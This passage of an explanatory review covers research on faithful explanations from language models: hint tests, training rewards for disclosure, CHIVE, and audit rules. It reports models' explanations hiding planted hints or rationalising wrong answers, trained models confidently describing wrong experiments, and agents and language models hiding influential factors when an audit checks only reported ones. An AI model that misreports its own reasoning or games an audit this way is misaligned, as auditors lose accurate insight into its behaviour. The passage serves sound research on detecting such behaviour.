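| Larger reward model, with causal evidence | 23.6 | 12.3 |
| Smaller reward model, text only | 25.7 | 13.2 |
| Smaller reward model, with causal evidence | 22.8 | 7.4 |

The harm from judging text alone varied. The larger reward model made pronoun explanations clearly worse, but the smaller one did not. On algebra, the increase was small when the model always chose its most probable next word, and larger (from 27.2% to about 34%) when the researchers took the majority answer from 16 samples. The causal evidence helped in most comparisons, though much less on algebra.

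The researchers added the admission whether or not the model had already made one, so the reward model penalised using the cue and gave no credit for admitting it. The remedy therefore mainly teaches a model to stop using a forbidden cue. This is useful, but someone must already know which cue to forbid, and an auditor is often looking for causes that nobody has thought to forbid.

### One loss for accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility

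An earlier approach put both qualities into the training objective. *UNIREX* (2021) trains a classifier together with an extractor, a second component that gives each word an importance score. The objective has three parts:

loss = task loss + α_f · faithfulness loss + α_p · plausibility loss

The task loss penalises wrong answers. The faithfulness loss could, for example, be based on the deletion tests, and the plausibility loss pushes the extractor's scores towards the words that people marked. The weights α_f and α_p set how much the faithfulness and plausibility losses count. After training, the classifier makes a prediction and the extractor then highlights words for that prediction.

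The developer's choice of weights can determine whether an explanation reveals a fault. Suppose the film classifier relies on the studio's name, and that highlighting "superb" gives a faithfulness loss of 0.9 and a plausibility loss of 0.1, while highlighting the studio gives losses of 0.1 and 0.9. If α_f = 1 and α_p = 0.5, the total loss is 0.95 for "superb" and 0.55 for the studio, so training favours highlighting the studio, which reveals the fault. If α_p is raised to 2, the totals are 1.1 and 1.9, and training favours "superb", which hides it.

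Joint training can also change the classifier. If the classifier learns to rely on "superb", highlighting that word makes both losses low. This doesn't help an auditor who has to explain an existing classifier, because the explanation would describe the altered model instead.

### Planting a cause and checking for disclosure

Self-explanations need a different kind of training signal because they are free text. Most of this work uses the hint test, in which researchers plant a known cue in the question, as Eftekharizadeh did with his domain expert. A typical hint is a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If adding the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. Agarwal and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one always came first. The pattern led models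 to wrong answers, and their explanations changed to support those answers.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned this test into a reward. In one of their examples, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If inserting the word "secretly" changes the answer to taking credit, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy.

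1. The untrained model answers each question with and without an inserted word or a hint about someone's opinion. The influence I is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they agree.
2. The model receives the altered question with its own answer and writes 16 explanations of that answer.
3. A program checks whether each explanation mentions the insertion. The mention M is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise.
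4. The reward is 1 if M = I and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning makes explanations that score above their group's average more likely.

The reward penalises explanations that omit a real influence or blame a word that had no effect. The insertion changed the answer in half the training examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would earn an average reward of only 0.5.

Cheah and colleagues measured success by the correlation between whether an insertion influenced the model's answer (I) and whether the model mentioned it (M). If half the insertions were influential, a model that mentioned 83% of those and 17% of the others would score 0.66. With inserted words, training raised the correlation from near zero to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. With hints about opinions, they report 0.66 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen, but they give the same two figures for a separate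 experiment, so one pair may be a mistake.

In that separate experiment, they trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models learned to do this on questions like those in training, but when asked for an explanation, they still tended to say the word had made no difference.

The skill carried over to new datasets better than to new kinds of insertion. After training only on inserted words, Llama-3.1-8B reached a correlation of 0.18 on opinions. This is weak, but higher than memorising the inserted words would give. Training on opinions did not carry over to inserted words, and Qwen3-8B showed no transfer in either direction.

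The labels may also have become outdated during training, because the researchers measured influence only once, beforehand, and an insertion that changed the original model's answer may not change the trained model's. They acknowledge that the gains may partly come from the model's answers shifting towards the old labels.

The reward depends on only one item in the explanation, so the model could invent the rest. Explanations also became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion, and nobody scored their plausibility. A developer could add a separate incentive for readability, as Anthropic did for NLAs.

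### Gains of 35 points and 2 points

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained the reasoning that models write before they answer. They rewarded reasoning that helped a second language model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. To change the question, they either removed a hint from it or had a language model write a related one, for example by replacing "most" with "least" or a mineral mixture with a gas mixture.

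The simulator predicts the model's answer once with the reasoning and once without it. If the prediction with the reasoning is wrong, the model rewrites the reasoning, and the researchers keep the first of up to ten attempts that leads the simulator to the right answer. Training then makes good reasoning r⁺ more likely and bad reasoning r⁻ less likely. Leaving out a small constant added for numerical stability, the loss is

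−R · log p(r⁺) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(r⁻))

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the reasoning and its answer. The weight R depends on whether the reasoning made the simulator's prediction better or worse than it was without the reasoning. Rewriting made training about five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone.

This method lets a model follow a hint as long as it discloses this in its reasoning, so a trained model may defer to the Stanford professor as often as before. That suits an auditor better than Ferreira and colleagues' remedy, because it aims to show what caused an answer and leaves people to decide whether that cause is acceptable.

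For hints, Hase and Potts scored how well the simulator detected their influence:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

For example, if the simulator detected 25% of the influenced answers and correctly judged 96% of the others to be uninfluenced, the score would be 49%. With rates of 80% and 90%, it would be 85%. Training raised the score on hints by about 35 points, but raised the simulator's accuracy on the related questions by only about 2 points.

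These two figures show that the same method achieves much less when the researchers have not planted the cause. They do not measure how well one trained model transfers from hints to ordinary questions, because the researchers trained separately for each setting and used different scores. The second test was also harder because the researchers had picked related questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer.

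One likely reason is that the model can easily disclose a hint by adding a sentence about the professor to its reasoning. Hase and Potts say that rewriting might typically fix 90% of the failures with hints but only about half of those with related questions, where no single sentence is missing. Models can also learn a narrow rule about hints. Training on hints in favour of an answer improved disclosure of new hints of that type, but not of hints against an answer.

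Natural causes can be much less obvious. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model chose it in 30 of 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. Moving the show to the end reduced this to 4 of 30. Training a model to mention professors' opinions would not necessarily teach it to mention the order of a list.

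### Training on causes found in real conversations

Karvonen and colleagues tried to broaden the training data with CHIVE, their pipeline that edits prompts to test what drives a model's natural behaviour. They showed a model its own conversation, described a possible edit and asked whether it would change the behaviour. They then ran the edit to determine the correct yes-or-no answer. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. The larger model had also run the investigations of its own behaviour, so its improvement could not have come from a stronger model's knowledge.

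Both models improved on new investigations, including some that used conversations from a source absent from training. Their probability of ranking a true claim above a false one came within 0.03 of that of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations. They also improved on hint tests, although the training had not targeted hints. This transfer is broader than in the earlier studies, which reported gains only on closely related hints or datasets.

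The researchers then trained the same models to write open-ended explanations, using reports of the investigations as examples. Each report listed the supposed causes, the experiments that supported them and the hypotheses that had failed. The table compares the two kinds of training on a test in which users gave their opinion of a moral dispute. It shows how often each model attributed its answer to that opinion, both when the opinion had changed the answer and when it had not.

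| Model and task | Opinion mattered, before training | Opinion mattered, after | Opinion didn't matter, before training | Opinion didn't matter, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, yes/no prediction | 100% | 82% | 100% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, open explanation | 1% | 84% | 1% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, yes/no prediction | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, open explanation | 0% | 61% | 0% | 31% |

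When answering yes or no, Qwen3-8B learned to distinguish cases in which the opinion had mattered from those in which it had not, but its written explanations went from almost never mentioning the opinion to citing it as an influence nearly every time. These explanations would have scored very well on a test that counted only disclosures of real influence. The larger model's explanations, by contrast, became more accurate. Their accuracy across this test and one with hints in multiple-choice questions rose from 59% to 68%, slightly above the 64% for Opus 4.8. The larger model's yes/no answers were much more cautious and still missed most of the cases in which the opinion had mattered.

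For natural behaviours, the researchers gave the written explanations to other language models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models confidently described specific experiments, but the descriptions were often wrong.

The difference between the two tasks probably comes partly from the training targets. The yes/no answers were measured results, whereas the reports contained an investigator's interpretation. The reports also gave figures from real experiments, which a model trained to imitate them has to guess because it hasn't run any. The model can therefore learn to sound like a careful investigator without identifying the cause, and a reader would find that style very plausible.

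There was some evidence that the explanations had improved. When a behaviour had a single clear trigger, such as one phrase in the prompt, the trained models mentioned that trigger more often. Karvonen and colleagues consider this evidence preliminary because the same pipeline produced both the training data and the test. They also suggest that judging explanations by prediction may understate their quality, since a correct account of a long conversation may not address the specific edit being asked about.

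### Whether models know their own causes

Training a model to explain itself would be especially valuable if the model could use information about its internal state that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models can do this by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. A model with special access to the causes of its behaviour should predict that behaviour better than the other model could after the same training, but neither model did.

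The trained models therefore seem to predict behaviour from patterns in the training data, as an outside observer could. But earlier work with the same two models found an advantage on hint tests. The researchers suggest that special access may be fragile, or may appear only after a model has learned more about its general behaviour than it could from their data. For now, an auditor could train a separate model to predict the audited model's behaviour, without altering the audited model.

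A developer who does train the model itself can reduce the problem of outdated labels by penalising changes to its ordinary responses. In another run, the researchers applied this penalty to Qwen3-8B while it learned to answer questions about itself. Its behaviour stayed almost the same, so its answers still described nearly the same model that the researchers had tested. The penalty did not make its predictions more accurate, but it would let developers add this training at the end with almost no change to the finished model's behaviour.

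### Which factors the auditor checks

The training methods above check a cause that the researchers have chosen. When a model reports the importance of many factors, an auditor may be able to check only a few of them. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that how the auditor chooses which factors to check can reward a model for hiding causes.

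Suppose that replacing a factor changes the model's answer with probability Δ, and the model reports its importance as p. The auditor replaces the factor n times and measures the share of changed answers. The penalty is the squared difference between p and this share, which on average is

(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The first term is zero if the report is truthful. The second comes from measurement error and penalizes the model even when the report is truthful.

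If the auditor checks only factors that the model reports as important, the model can avoid a penalty by reporting that none are. Suppose there are two factors, each with Δ = 0.5, and the auditor checks one of them with three replacements. Truthfully reporting 0.5 for both carries an expected penalty of 0.25/3, or 0.083. Reporting 0 for both leaves the auditor nothing to check, so there is no penalty. If the auditor instead picks a factor at random, reporting 0 for both carries an expected penalty of 0.25 + 0.083, or 0.333, compared with 0.083 for the truthful report.

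Zhang and colleagues calculated the best strategy for a simulated agent, using measured effects from 4,000 cases. When the chance of a check was proportional to reported importance, the agent falsely reported that 36.9% of the factors had no influence. When checks did not depend on the report, it was always truthful. Choosing 10% of the checks independently of the report was enough to make about 98% of its reports truthful. The pattern was similar for three scoring formulas, so how factors were chosen for checking mattered more than the formula. Adding a bonus for each reported factor led the agent to exaggerate factors that had no effect.

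A reserve of 10% is not always enough. In the example with two factors, the silent model's expected penalty is 0.333 times the reserved share, so the model gains from being truthful only if that share exceeds 25%. If both factors changed the answer 90% of the time, a reserve of about 4% would be enough. When the effects are uncertain, an auditor should keep a larger reserve or use more replacements per check.

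The researchers tested whether five language models would follow these incentives when choosing from a menu of possible reports. When the menu listed each report's expected payoff, the models nearly always hid the factors under the first rule and told the truth when checks did not depend on the report. They responded much less when they saw only a description of the rule. In repeated rounds with feedback, they moved in the predicted direction, but the researchers consider this weak evidence.

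None of these experiments trained a model under either rule. Reinforcement learning might still teach a model that leaving out factors earns more reward, even if the model could not work this out from a description of the rule. Ordinary audits of highlighted words carry the same risk. If the film classifier's explanation highlights only "superb" and the auditor tests only that word, the auditor will not find out whether the studio's name affected the classification.

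### Models built to be explained

Developers can also design a model so that its explanation is part of the computation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs that extends the idea behind the dermatologists' concept model to general text. To train it, the company built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text.

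Steerling-8B combines concepts just before it predicts a word. The calculation is additive, so each possible word's score divides exactly:

word score = contribution of named concepts + contribution of everything else

An auditor can see how much each concept contributed to a word and suppress a concept to see what changes. The design also eases a problem with deletion tests, which must replace a deleted word with something. The model was trained to fill in hidden words, so hiding a word produces a familiar input that is less likely to disturb the model in unintended ways.

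Madsen and colleagues report that the concept component made models slightly worse than ordinary ones trained with the same amount of computation, but that the difference did not grow across a thousandfold range of computation. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That gap reflects less training as well as the design, so the comparison at equal computation better shows how much the interpretable design reduces performance. These are the developer's own results, and no model in the study was close to the size of today's leading systems.

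The exact division also covers only the last step. It shows how much a concept contributed to a word, but not why the earlier layers activated that concept or whether its name describes everything it responds to. If a concept named "praise" also responded to a particular film studio, the measure of its contribution to a positive review would be exact, but the label would hide the studio's influence. The part of the score that comes from outside the named concepts has no labels.
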